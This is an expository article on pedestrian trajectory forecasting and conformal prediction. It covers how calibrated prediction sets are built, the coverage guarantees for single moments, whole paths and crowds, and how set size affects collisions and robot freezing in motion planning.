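# Calibrated prediction sets for pedestrian trajectories and their use in safe motion planning

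## Forecasting where a pedestrian will walk

Pedestrian trajectory forecasting predicts where a person on foot will be over the next few seconds from their recent positions. Self-driving cars and mobile robots depend on it because they must choose a path before they can see where the people around them will go. No forecast is exact, so the planner, the software that chooses the machine's path, also needs an estimate of how far off the forecast may be. A calibrated prediction set provides this estimate as a region on the ground, large enough to contain the person's true position with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The size of the region is usually determined by a statistical procedure called conformal prediction.

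A forecaster is a model that takes a pedestrian's recent positions in the plane, x₁ to x₈, and predicts their future positions, y₁ to y₁₂. On the standard benchmarks, the positions are 0.4 seconds apart, so the forecaster sees 3.2 seconds of walking and predicts the next 4.8 seconds, called the horizon. Many forecasters also use the positions of neighbouring pedestrians, and some use a map of the walkable ground. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) defines the output as K plausible paths per person, where K is often 20.

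A robot or car forecasts the path of every pedestrian near it, and each forecast soon goes out of date. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues describe a robot that crosses a university cafeteria by predicting how everyone will move, taking one step along the best path, observing everyone again, and repeating this until it arrives. Their overhead cameras updated the pedestrians' positions about 20 times a second. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) gives 10 updates a second as an example for a car.

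Forecasts can be computed fast enough for such rates. Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026), in *DD-MDN*, report 15.5 milliseconds for a batch of 64 inputs on a desktop graphics card. The time needed to observe a pedestrian is a bigger problem. Hetzel, Reichert and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Probabilistic Human Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Applications*, argue that a critical situation in traffic has usually passed before a car has collected 3.2 seconds of someone's walking. When their own small network was given half a second of observation instead of two seconds, its average error, counting only the best of 20 guesses, rose from 0.28 to 0.38 metres.

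### A person at the kerb

Suppose a woman is walking at 1.25 metres a second straight towards a kerb 2 metres ahead. At the kerb, she may carry on into the road or turn left and follow the pavement. Her path is the same either way for the first 1.6 seconds, which is four steps of the forecast. After 4.8 seconds, she will be either 4 metres into the road or 4 metres along the pavement from where she turned.

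If both futures are equally likely, their average puts her 2 metres into the road and 2 metres to the left. To get there, she would have to walk diagonally into the road, which she does in neither future. The average is also 2.8 metres from her actual position in both cases.

Suppose a pedestrian will either cross the road or turn. Let a be her final position if she crosses, b her final position if she turns, and p the probability that she crosses. The expected squared error of a forecast c is then p|a − c|² + (1 − p)|b − c|², which is smallest when c is pa + (1 − p)b, the weighted average of the two positions. A forecaster that minimises squared error and may give only one path will therefore tend towards this average, even though she will end up at a or b. More training data only brings the forecast closer to the average. Such a forecast can make a collision more likely. In an example where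 p is 20 per cent and the average is 0.8 metres into the road from the kerb, a car that steers around that point towards the middle of the road steers towards where she will be if she crosses.

Cui and colleagues show the same thing with vehicles. As a car neared an intersection, a network limited to one path predicted roughly the mean of going straight and turning right. A network allowed two paths predicted both, and gave the turn slightly more probability. Three time steps later, the car had kept going straight and the predicted probability of the turn had dropped sharply.

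When Cui and colleagues trained the network on the probability-weighted error of all its paths, the error at six seconds stayed near 4.1 metres whether it had one path or four, because the paths converged. They fixed this by finding, for each training example, the path closest to what really happened and correcting only that path's positions, while raising its probability and lowering the others'. Over many examples, one path comes to represent turning and another going straight.

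### Modes, samples and a confusing word

Each distinct future, such as crossing or staying on the pavement, is a mode. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) defines the task as predicting K paths that each represent one plausible mode of behaviour. However, K predicted paths do not always represent K different modes. For example, twenty paths may all follow the pavement with small differences, and so represent only one mode.

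A stochastic forecaster draws random sample paths, so two runs on the same input differ. A deterministic forecaster gives the same output for the same input. That output may be one path or a list of paths, with or without probabilities. The network of Cui and colleagues predicts several modes but is deterministic in this sense.

Most current forecasters belong to one or more of these families:

- Recurrent networks read the past positions one at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next.
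- Variational autoencoders describe the possible futures with a small number of hidden random variables, and each new draw of those variables gives a new path.
- Mixture density networks output the centres, spreads and weights of several Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, so that one can sit in the road and another on the pavement.
- Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in repeated steps until a path is left.
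- Flow models learn a continuous transformation that carries noise to paths.

These model families can be combined. The 2024 network of Hetzel and colleagues is recurrent with a mixture density output, and their DD-MDN puts a diffusion model before the mixture. *SpecFlow* (Xu, Han and Zhou, 2026) presents a flow model that turns noise into accelerations, then uses fixed equations to compute velocities and positions from them. It produces 20 joint futures for everyone in the scene. Diffusion and flow models of this kind are stochastic, whereas a plain mixture density network always returns the same mixture for the same input. Its output is random only if paths are sampled from that mixture.

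The literature uses "deterministic" inconsistently. Finet and colleagues use it for a model that predicts a single path. *Collaborative-Distilled Diffusion Models (CDDM) for Accelerated and Lightweight Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses it in nearly the same way, for a single best guess without a probability. But in the DD-MDN paper, Hetzel and colleagues use it for any set of paths without an uncertainty estimate, even if the model drew those paths at random. Social-GAN, which generates paths from random noise, is therefore stochastic for Finet and colleagues but deterministic in the DD-MDN paper.

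### How far off the points may be

Suppose a stochastic forecaster returns 20 paths for a woman at the kerb, of which 14 follow the pavement and 6 enter the road. *Three Steps to Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (2021) points out that a sampled path has no probability of its own beyond an equal share, here 5 per cent. The shares of the six crossing paths add up to 30 per cent, but this is the right probability of crossing only if the forecaster draws each type of path as often as people choose it. The usual metric does not test for this, because it measures only the error of the best path among the 20, so a forecaster can score well by spreading its guesses. Xu and colleagues state that their example forecasts do not measure calibration or likelihood.

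The 20 points also don't indicate how far the woman may be from the nearest one. If she crosses, she might be within 20 centimetres of a predicted point or only within 2 metres, and the planner has to leave more room in the second case.

The simplest way to allow for forecast error is a fixed safety margin, such as a one-metre circle around every predicted point. This needs no statistics, but forecast errors are far from constant. In the vehicle tests of Cui and colleagues, the one-path network was off by 0.34 metres at one second and by 4.14 metres at six seconds. A margin sized for the first second is much too small by the sixth, and enlarging it to fit the sixth closes off most of the street at the start. An engineer who picks one metre also doesn't know how often people will step outside it.

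The planner can also use the forecaster's own probabilities. A Gaussian forecast gives ellipses that should contain 39, 86 and 99 per cent of the true positions, and the planner can be set to avoid any one of them. Unlike a fixed margin, the ellipses adapt to the person and the time step, but their percentages are often wrong. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) counted how many true positions fell inside the ellipses of Social-LSTM, a well-known recurrent forecaster. In the ETH scene, a small recording of pedestrians, the 99 per cent ellipse contained about 82 per cent of them and the 86 per cent ellipse about 67 per cent. This is a bad case, because the forecaster had overfitted that scene. In the larger UNIV scene, the 99 per cent ellipse contained nearly 97 per cent.

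Hetzel and colleagues (2024) found that four other forecasters also gave unreliable probabilities. They calculate a reliability score as 100 per cent minus the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, and ask for at least 95. On the ETH-UCY recordings, the most common pedestrian benchmark, the four scores ranged from about 65 for Trajectron++, a variational autoencoder, to about 87 for the flow model FlowChain. Hetzel and colleagues' own network scored 91, also below the target. Accuracy was a poor guide to reliability, since the diffusion model MID had the lowest position errors of the five but a lower reliability score than FlowChain.

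Researchers disagree about the cause. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues blame the usual training target, the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecaster for giving low probability density to what happened. They argue that a network can reduce it by improving the centre of its distribution without learning a sensible spread. The DD-MDN paper defends the same target on the ground that the true distribution gets the best expected score, and it reports reliability between about 92 and 98 per cent on three benchmarks. Both may well be right, because the mathematical argument concerns the expected score over all cases and guarantees little about a network fitted to a few minutes of video.

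Another option is a prediction set with measured coverage, which is the share of cases in which the pedestrian's true position lies inside the set. To calibrate the set, one takes recordings that were not used to build the forecaster, checks how often a region of a given size would have contained the pedestrian, and adjusts the size until the coverage matches the target. This works with any type of forecaster, even one whose probabilities are poor, because the recorded misses determine the final size. A set with 90 per cent coverage should contain the true position in 90 of 100 such forecasts, but this rate is not the probability that one particular set contains the pedestrian.

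A set that covers the whole street never misses, but it is useless. Sets should therefore be judged by their area as well as their coverage, and between two sets with equal coverage, the smaller one is better. Suppose the woman always ends within half a metre of one of her two likely end points. Two circles of that radius, one around each point, cover her with a total area of 1.6 square metres. A single circle centred on the average of the two points takes 25 square metres just to reach them. Higher confidence also requires larger regions. Averaged over four traffic datasets, the 95 per cent regions of Hetzel and colleagues (2024) were nearly five times as large as their 68 per cent regions.

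### Sets that are too small or too large

If the prediction set is too small, the planner treats ground the pedestrian may soon occupy as free, and the machine can hit her. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested this by placing a simulated robot in recorded crowds, with forecasters trained either in the usual way or with an added penalty for poor calibration. With one forecaster in the UNIV scene, better calibration cut collisions from 29 to 15 per cent of 52 runs. With Social-LSTM in the ETH scene, where the penalty hardly improved calibration, collisions rose from 9 to 16 per cent of 44 runs, a difference of about three runs. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the idea that better-calibrated regions help prevent collisions. With such regions, the robot also often took more time, because it made longer detours or waited for people to pass.

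If the prediction sets are too large, they merge and leave no gap for the robot. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the scene passes a certain complexity, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements, although a usable path typically exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) discussed the problem earlier in *Unfreezing the robot*. A simple forecaster that assumes constant velocity easily causes it, because its uncertainty about each person grows the further ahead it predicts. Both stopping and dodging can be unsafe. One of Trautman's robots ran into a wall while trying to make way for people.

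Milder forms of this failure appear well before a crowd is dense. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that creeps across an intersection. It cites a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, below the density at which a robot stopped. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), on robots that guide blind people, attributes needless stops to inflated safety zones around pedestrians and describes the problem as unsolved.

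Better forecasts cannot entirely prevent a robot from freezing. Trautman argues that a robot may freeze even if it knows every individual's path exactly. People walking towards it shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, but they would make room if it kept moving. A planner that treats their movements as independent of the robot's cannot find that opening. In 488 runs through a cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues found that a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best planner with one. An operator walked near the robot throughout and probably influenced the crowd, but this was true for every planner they tested. Shrinking the prediction sets reduces freezing caused by exaggerated uncertainty, but not freezing caused by failing to account for people stepping aside.

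## How conformal prediction builds a set with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction chooses the size of a prediction set by ranking the errors a forecaster made on earlier cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the earliest form to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the first book on the method in 2005. The general form, full conformal prediction, requires retraining the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical when the model is a neural network and every point on the pavement is a candidate. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction in 2002. It takes less computation because it splits the data, training the model once on one part and measuring its errors on the other.

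### From past errors to a disc

Take one pedestrian and one future moment, 4.8 seconds from now, and a forecaster that predicts a single position for her. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, build a set around such a forecast in the following way:

1. Divide the recordings into training data and calibration data, and train the forecaster on the training data alone.
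2. Run the forecaster on each of the n calibration cases and measure the distance between the predicted position and the true one. This distance is the nonconformity score.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a failure probability δ and take the score with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Draw a disc with that score as its radius around each new forecast.

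Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and δ is 0.1. The rank is then 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 1.3 metres, every new forecast gets a disc with a radius of 1.3 metres, which covers 5.3 square metres. Nine calibration pedestrians ended up more than 1.3 metres from their forecasts, and the disc would be the same whether their errors were 2 metres or 20.

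The same five steps work for any forecaster, but a poor forecaster gets a larger disc. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even a score made of random noise gives valid coverage, although the sets are useless.

### Why the rank gives the coverage

The car draws the disc before the new pedestrian has walked, so her score cannot be computed yet. Together with the 99 calibration scores, it will make 100 scores. If no two are equal, hers will have a rank between 1 and 100. If her case is the same kind as the others, each rank has a probability of 1 in 100.

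Her true position lies inside the disc exactly when her score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means that it is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. Her score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the probability of coverage is 90 per cent.

For other values of n and δ, the same count gives a coverage of ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉/(n+1), which is never below 1 − δ and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can raise the coverage but cannot lower it.

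The argument also explains why the formula has n+1 in it. With 10 calibration cases and a 90 per cent target, a new score falls at or below the ninth smallest score with a probability of only 9/11, or 82 per cent, even though that score covers nine of the ten calibration cases. The formula gives the tenth score, which raises the coverage to 10/11, or 91 per cent.

The proof uses exchangeability only to show that all ranks are equally likely. The n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. The proof assumes nothing else about how people walk. If the new pedestrian comes from a different population, for example runners when the calibration data contain only walkers,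 her rank is no longer uniform and the 90 per cent coverage guarantee no longer follows.

Reusing the training data for calibration breaks exchangeability too. A network usually fits the examples it trained on more closely than new ones, so their scores are too small and make the disc too small. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) therefore rules out any training errors in the calibration data. An engineer makes a less obvious version of the same mistake by calibrating two forecasters and keeping the one with the lower error on the calibration data. Those data have then been used to build the system, and the guarantee may fail, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note in an exercise. A third batch of recordings, used only for choosing between forecasters, avoids the problem.

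### How many calibration cases are needed

With eight calibration cases and δ at 0.1, the formula selects the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight. Lindemann and colleagues handle this by adding an infinite score to the list. The disc then has an infinite radius and covers the whole plane, so the guarantee still holds but the planner cannot use the disc. A finite radius requires at least 1/δ − 1 calibration cases, which is nine for 90 per cent coverage and 99 for 99 per cent.

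At this minimum, the radius is the largest score in the calibration data, so one tracking error, such as a camera confusing two people, can set the size of every disc. With a larger sample, the radius can be smaller than the scores of a few bad cases. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) gives an infinite score to any calibration case where the forecaster returns no valid prediction. With 99 cases and δ at 0.1, the radius stays finite with up to nine such failures.

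### Average, deployed and measured coverage

The rank argument treats the calibration cases and the new pedestrian as one random draw, so its 90 per cent coverage is an average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have collected. In practice, the engineer collects one sample, computes one radius and uses it for every pedestrian the car meets. If that sample contains unusually predictable people, the radius will be too small to cover 90 per cent of later pedestrians.

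The coverage of that one deployed system is a random number with a known distribution. It equals the percentile, among all the scores the population could produce, of the calibration score that became the radius. For independent cases without ties, the percentiles of the calibration scores are independent random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With n = 99 and δ = 0.1, the coverage is the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers, which has a Beta(90,10) distribution. Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is δ(1−δ)/(n+2), so its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points.

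The average guarantee is weak for a single system. Under this distribution, about 46 per cent of calibration samples lead to a deployed coverage below 90 per cent, and about 6 per cent to a coverage below 85 per cent. More data narrow the spread slowly, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically give a deployed coverage between 88 and 92 per cent.

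An engineer who wants more assurance can use a higher rank. With 99 cases, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th cuts the chance that deployed coverage falls below 90 per cent from 46 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this a two-level guarantee, because it specifies both a coverage and the confidence that the calibrated system reaches it. They also point out that moving up a few ranks can enlarge the disc much more than necessary, because large errors are rare and the highest scores may therefore lie far apart.

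The two-level guarantee also needs more data. The table gives the smallest number of independent calibration cases that allows a finite radius. The last column uses a confidence of 95 per cent.

| Target coverage | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for the two-level guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, argue that safety-critical applications require the two-level guarantee, although most research proves only the average one. This seems right for a car that uses one radius for years. However, exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, while the Beta distribution used in the two-level guarantee requires cases that are independent and come from the same population. Without independence, the percentiles of the calibration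 scores may not settle near the population's true percentiles, however many scores are collected.

Instead of these quantities, published papers usually report measured coverage, the share of a finite test set that fell inside the discs. Measured coverage also depends on which test cases were drawn. For a system calibrated on 99 cases, the formula of Angelopoulos and Bates gives it a standard deviation of 4.2 points with 100 test cases and 3.1 points with 1,000. A result of 86 or 94 per cent on 100 pedestrians is therefore no sign that the method is faulty or especially good.

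To check an implementation, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend shuffling the held-out data many times, each time calibrating on one part and testing on the rest, then averaging the coverage. If the implementation is correct, the average should be close to 90 per cent. This confirms the average guarantee, but coverage for the one split that an engineer deploys may still be several points lower.

### What counts as one case

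All these numbers depend on n, which is easy to miscount in pedestrian recordings. Each benchmark forecast uses a window of 20 positions. A woman who stays in view for 40 positions, or 16 seconds, supplies 21 windows if a new one starts at every position. Neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 positions, so if the forecaster misses her turn at the kerb in one window, it will probably miss it in several others.

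*Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that samples from one trajectory are neither independent nor exchangeable. The usual remedy is to treat each whole trajectory as one case. Positions within a trajectory can then depend on each other, however strongly, because only the trajectories need to be exchangeable.

Counting windows instead of pedestrians can reduce coverage below the target, as an extreme example shows. Suppose five pedestrians supply 20 windows each, and all the windows of one person have practically the same score. An engineer who wants 90 per cent coverage and counts 100 cases takes the 91st smallest score, which belongs to the least predictable of the five people. A sixth pedestrian is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so the disc covers her with a probability of 5/6, or 83 per cent. With the correct count, n = 5, the radius would have been infinite,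 showing that there were too few data for the target.

With 50 people and 20 windows each, the average coverage recovers to 46/51, or 90 per cent. But the deployed coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, while an engineer who treats the 1,000 windows as independent would expect about 1. Overlapping windows can therefore barely change the average coverage but make the coverage of a single deployed system much less certain than it appears.

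Work on time series suggests that dependence between errors also lowers average coverage. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) simulated a series in which errors close together in time share some of their random noise. Coverage fell below the 90 per cent target whenever errors were dependent in this way. The shortfall grew with the length of time over which errors were related and shrank as n grew. They also prove a bound on the shortfall that follows the same pattern for a broad class of series. They predicted the next point of the same series, whereas a car meets new people, so the size of the shortfall does not carry over directly.

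People in the same scene do not move independently. A family walks at one pace, and a cyclist who rides into a crowd makes everyone swerve at once, so a single surprise produces many large scores. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by treating the joint movement of everyone present as one draw. With several pedestrians per scene, the simplest safe choice is to pick one window at random from each scene, but this discards most of the data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) offers a method for repeated measurements from the same source that keeps all of them and restores the average guarantee.

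The choice of unit also determines what the 90 per cent refers to. Slow walkers stay in view longer than runners, so they contribute more windows. If people who pass quickly are harder to predict, a radius calibrated on all windows may cover 90 per cent of windows but a smaller share of people.

Calibrating on the pedestrian's own past would avoid mixing data from different people, but there is rarely time to collect enough of it. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) considers sets built from one subject's data alone. Such sets need at least 10 observations for 90 per cent coverage, one more than in the table because the paper treats borderline values slightly differently. Collecting ten non-overlapping 8-second windows would take 80 seconds, and the windows would also have to be exchangeable.

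### Coverage without a correct distribution

In a second sense of the word, a forecaster's predicted distribution is "calibrated" if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that its 90 per cent ellipse contains 90 per cent of true positions. For a Gaussian, a formula gives the size of this ellipse, but the formula is right only if the Gaussian accurately describes the distribution of true positions.

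Suppose a forecaster predicts a circular Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction. Its 90 per cent region is a circle with a radius of 1.07 metres. If the true errors are Gaussian but have a standard deviation of 0.75 metres, that circle contains only 64 per cent of them. With plenty of calibration data, split conformal prediction would set the radius at about 1.6 metres, because the calibration scores reflect the larger spread. It would also reach 90 per cent coverage if the errors were not Gaussian, because the rank argument does not depend on the shape of their distribution.

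Angelopoulos and Bates note that real outcomes are usually not Gaussian, so a Gaussian model's predicted spread could remain unreliable even with infinite data. Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-Output Conformal Prediction* that methods assuming normal errors systematically underestimate the uncertainty when locating points in medical images. Social-LSTM's ellipses also underestimated uncertainty in the ETH scene.

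A predicted spread can still be useful as part of the score. The engineer divides each distance by the standard deviation that the forecaster predicted for that case, then ranks the results as before. For the overconfident Gaussian above, the selected score would be about 3.2 instead of the theoretical 2.1, so the radius of every circle would grow by about half. People with larger predicted spreads would get larger circles. The average coverage holds even if the predicted spreads are badly wrong, but accurate spreads give the larger circles to the people whose movements are harder to predict.

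A calibrated distribution gives a planner a probability for every part of the street, including the probability that the woman at the kerb will step into the road. A conformal disc has a single coverage level for the whole region, so it does not show whether she is more likely to be in the half on the road or the half on the pavement.

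## Coverage of a moment, a whole path, a crowd and a type of pedestrian

Split conformal prediction, as described so far, gives a disc for one pedestrian at one future moment, and its 90 per cent is an average over all the pedestrians a car might meet. A planner usually needs more. Suppose a car approaches a crossing with five people near it, and its prediction sets carry the label "90 per cent coverage". The label could mean any of these claims:

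- At one chosen moment, such as 4.8 seconds from now, a person is inside her disc in 90 per cent of cases.
- A person stays inside her discs at all 12 steps of the forecast in 90 per cent of cases.
- All five people stay inside their discs at all 12 steps in 90 per cent of cases.
- People of every type, including those who turn into the road, stay inside their discs in 90 per cent of cases.

The rank argument proves coverage only for a single moment. Proving it for a whole path, a crowd or a type of pedestrian requires a different score, more data or both, and the strictest form of the claim about types cannot be proved.

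### From one moment to the whole path

An engineer can calibrate a separate disc for each of the 12 steps, with δ set to 0.1. Each disc then has a 90 per cent chance of containing the woman's position at its step. If misses at different steps were independent, the chance of her staying inside all 12 discs would be 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent.

Real misses are not independent across steps. If the forecaster expects the woman to cross and she turns at the kerb instead, she usually stays outside the discs once she has left them. Depending on how the misses are distributed, whole-path coverage can be anywhere from zero to 90 per cent. It is 90 per cent if the same tenth of people are missed at every step. It can fall to zero because 12 steps that each miss a tenth of people produce more misses than there are people, so everyone could be missed at least once.

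The simplest repair is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one event among several is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. The engineer gives each disc a failure probability of δ/12, so that

P(a miss at any step) ≤ P(a miss at step 1) + … + P(a miss at step 12) ≤ 12 × δ/12 = δ.

This holds however the misses depend on each other. Lindemann and colleagues use it to prove the whole-path guarantee behind their motion planner.

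Covering the whole path this way requires more calibration data and larger discs. With δ at 0.1, each disc needs a coverage of 99.2 per cent, and a finite radius requires at least 12/δ − 1 = 119 calibration paths instead of 9. If the errors at a step follow a circular Gaussian, its disc has about twice the area of the 90 per cent disc. The increase is greater if very large errors are more common than in a Gaussian.

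How much of the extra area is needed depends on how strongly misses at different steps are correlated. If they were independent, the enlarged discs would have a whole-path coverage of 90.4 per cent, almost exactly the target. If they all fell on the same people, coverage would be 99.2 per cent, and the discs would be much larger than necessary. Pedestrian errors tend to persist from step to step, so the union bound usually adds more area than needed.

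A whole-path guarantee also covers only one forecast, but a car makes a new one every fraction of a second. For this case, Lindemann and colleagues prove a second guarantee that holds over a whole trip, but only for the next-step disc, which is redrawn after each observation. The union bound then divides δ by the number of steps in the trip. A one-minute encounter has 150 steps of 0.4 seconds, so at δ = 0.1 the engineer would need at least 1,499 one-minute recordings.

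### One score for the whole path

The union bound is unnecessary if each path has only one score. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, use the largest error along the path, after multiplying the error at each step by a weight:

1. Split the calibration paths into two parts.
2. On the first part, choose one weight per step. The weights must add up to 1 and make the (1 − δ) percentile of the largest weighted error as small as possible.
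3. On the second part, compute the largest weighted error of each path and select one of these scores by the usual rank formula. Call it C.
4. For a new forecast, draw a disc at each step whose radius is C divided by that step's weight.

A new path's score is at most C exactly when the path stays inside every disc, so applying the rank argument once covers the whole path. At a 90 per cent target, nine paths in the second part are enough to make the radii finite.

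Errors grow with time, so without the weights, the errors near 4.8 seconds would determine almost every score. If C were 1.3 metres, the disc for 0.4 seconds from now would also have a radius of 1.3 metres, although the woman walks only half a metre in that time. Weighting early steps more heavily than late ones makes the discs grow with the errors.

The best weights are hard to find because they must minimise a percentile of many maxima. An exact formulation needs a yes-or-no variable for every path and step to mark where each path's weighted error is largest. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that replacing these variables with a requirement that each path's score be at least as large as all of its weighted errors gives the same optimal value. They also replace the percentile with a set of conditions, some of which require at least one of two non-negative quantities to be zero. Such a problem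 is called a linear complementarity program. In their pedestrian test, the simpler version took 0.2 seconds on average and the exact one took 0.5.

The rule for choosing weights favours tight discs at the early steps over a small total area. Since the weights add up to 1, minimising C is the same as minimising the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. An engineer who cares more about free space four seconds ahead can choose the weights by another rule, because the guarantee holds for any weights chosen without using the second part of the data.

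Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on 1,291 paths from ORCA, a simulator whose pedestrians steer around each other. Social-LSTM predicted 20 steps over 2.5 seconds, and the target coverage was 95 per cent. They used 50 paths to choose the weights, 596 to calibrate and the rest to test, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Average whole-path coverage was 95.6 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for the union bound, which gave much larger discs.

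The union bound did badly here because the misses were concentrated in a few paths. With 20 steps and a 95 per cent target, its formula selects the largest of roughly 600 calibration errors at every step. By the rank argument, that should give about 3 misses per 100 paths, counting every step. Only about 0.5 per cent of paths had any miss, so a path that left the discs did so at about six steps on average. The people were simulated, but persistent errors are just as likely when a real person makes an unexpected turn.

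The same comparison on the predicted altitude of a simulated fighter jet gave coverage of 95.3 and 99.3 per cent, with a smaller reduction in region size. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that very large errors were more common among the pedestrians, which enlarges the union bound's regions because they depend on extreme percentiles. In the jet test, using 400 of the 1,000 paths for the weights instead of 100, leaving fewer for calibration, made the regions slightly smaller but raised the standard deviation of coverage from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

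### Measuring how misses occur together

Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, keep a separate threshold for every step and measure how often the steps fail together. They do this with a copula, a function that describes how several quantities depend on each other, leaving aside how each is distributed on its own. Their method, CopulaCPTS, has five steps:

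1. Split the calibration paths into two halves.
2. Use the first half to convert errors into percentiles, separately for each step. An error of 1.3 metres might be at the 90th percentile after 4.8 seconds and at the 99th after 2 seconds.
3. Convert each path in the second half into a list of percentiles, one per step.
4. Search for a list of thresholds that at least 90 per cent of these paths stay below at every step, counting one imaginary path that always fails. Among such lists, look for the one with the smallest sum.
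5. Convert the thresholds back into metres to get the radii.

Thresholds near the 90th percentile are enough if all the misses involve the same people, but they must be near the 99th if misses are independent. The search adjusts the thresholds to the pattern in the data.

Sun and Yu tested CopulaCPTS on Argoverse, a set of recorded vehicle movements, with a network that used map data to predict the next 3 seconds in 30 steps. At a 90 per cent target, CopulaCPTS covered 90.2 per cent of whole paths with an average area of 126.8, while the union bound covered 98.8 per cent with an area of 396.9. The CopulaCPTS regions were therefore 68 per cent smaller in area, or about 43 per cent smaller in radius. In a noisy simulation of interacting particles, where the union bound covered only 94.5 per cent, the area fell much less, from 5.8 to 5.3.

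Sun and Yu state their guarantee for any thresholds that pass the count on the second half, but it can fail because the search chooses the thresholds on the same paths that it counts. Suppose the second half has nine paths and the errors at the 12 steps are independent. All nine paths must stay below the thresholds to reach 90 per cent, so the search sets each threshold at the largest of the nine errors at that step. A new path stays below any one threshold with a probability of 90 per cent, but below all 12 with a probability of only 28 per cent.

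This effect fades with many paths, which is consistent with the good result on Argoverse. Sun and Yu recommend the method only where calibration data are abundant. In a test on daily Covid-19 cases with 100 calibration series, one of three trials fell short of the target. A third batch of paths would restore the guarantee. The engineer would first fix the ratios between the radii, then calibrate one common multiplier on this batch, which the search had not used. Cleaveland and colleagues do essentially this with their weights.

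### Everyone in the scene

A coverage guarantee for each person's path does not extend to the whole group. If each of five people has a 90 per cent chance of staying inside their discs for the whole path, and their misses are independent, the chance that all five do so is 59 per cent.

The union bound also works for several people. With five people and 12 steps, each disc gets a failure probability of δ/60. At δ = 0.1, this requires at least 599 calibration paths. For Gaussian errors, each disc would have 2.8 times the area of the 90 per cent disc for one person at one moment.

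Lindemann and colleagues suggest using the largest error of anyone in the scene at a given step as the score, which avoids dividing δ among the people. With the weights of Cleaveland and colleagues, the largest weighted error over all people and steps gives one score for everyone over the whole horizon. Each recorded scene then counts as one calibration case. Nine scenes are enough for finite radii at 90 per cent coverage, not counting those used to choose the weights.

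One drawback is that the least predictable person sets the radius for everyone. If many calibration scenes included a running child, the disc around a man waiting for a bus would be larger too. Dividing each error by the forecaster's predicted spread for that person reduces this problem, if the forecaster predicts a larger spread for the child than for the man.

The number of people matters as well, because the largest of 20 errors tends to be larger than the largest of five. Suppose an engineer calibrates on scenes with five people whose errors are independent. Discs that contain all five people 90 per cent of the time contain each one about 98 per cent of the time. In a scene with 20 such people, the same discs contain everyone only 66 per cent of the time. If the calibration scenes have the same mix of crowd sizes as the streets where the car drives, average coverage is still right, but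 coverage is above average in quiet scenes and below average in busy ones. Separate radii for small and large crowds would reduce the difference.

### Between the time steps

Even a whole-path guarantee covers only 12 instants, spaced 0.4 seconds apart. A car at 36 kilometres an hour travels 4 metres in that time, so it could hit a pedestrian between two instants even if she was inside her disc at both.

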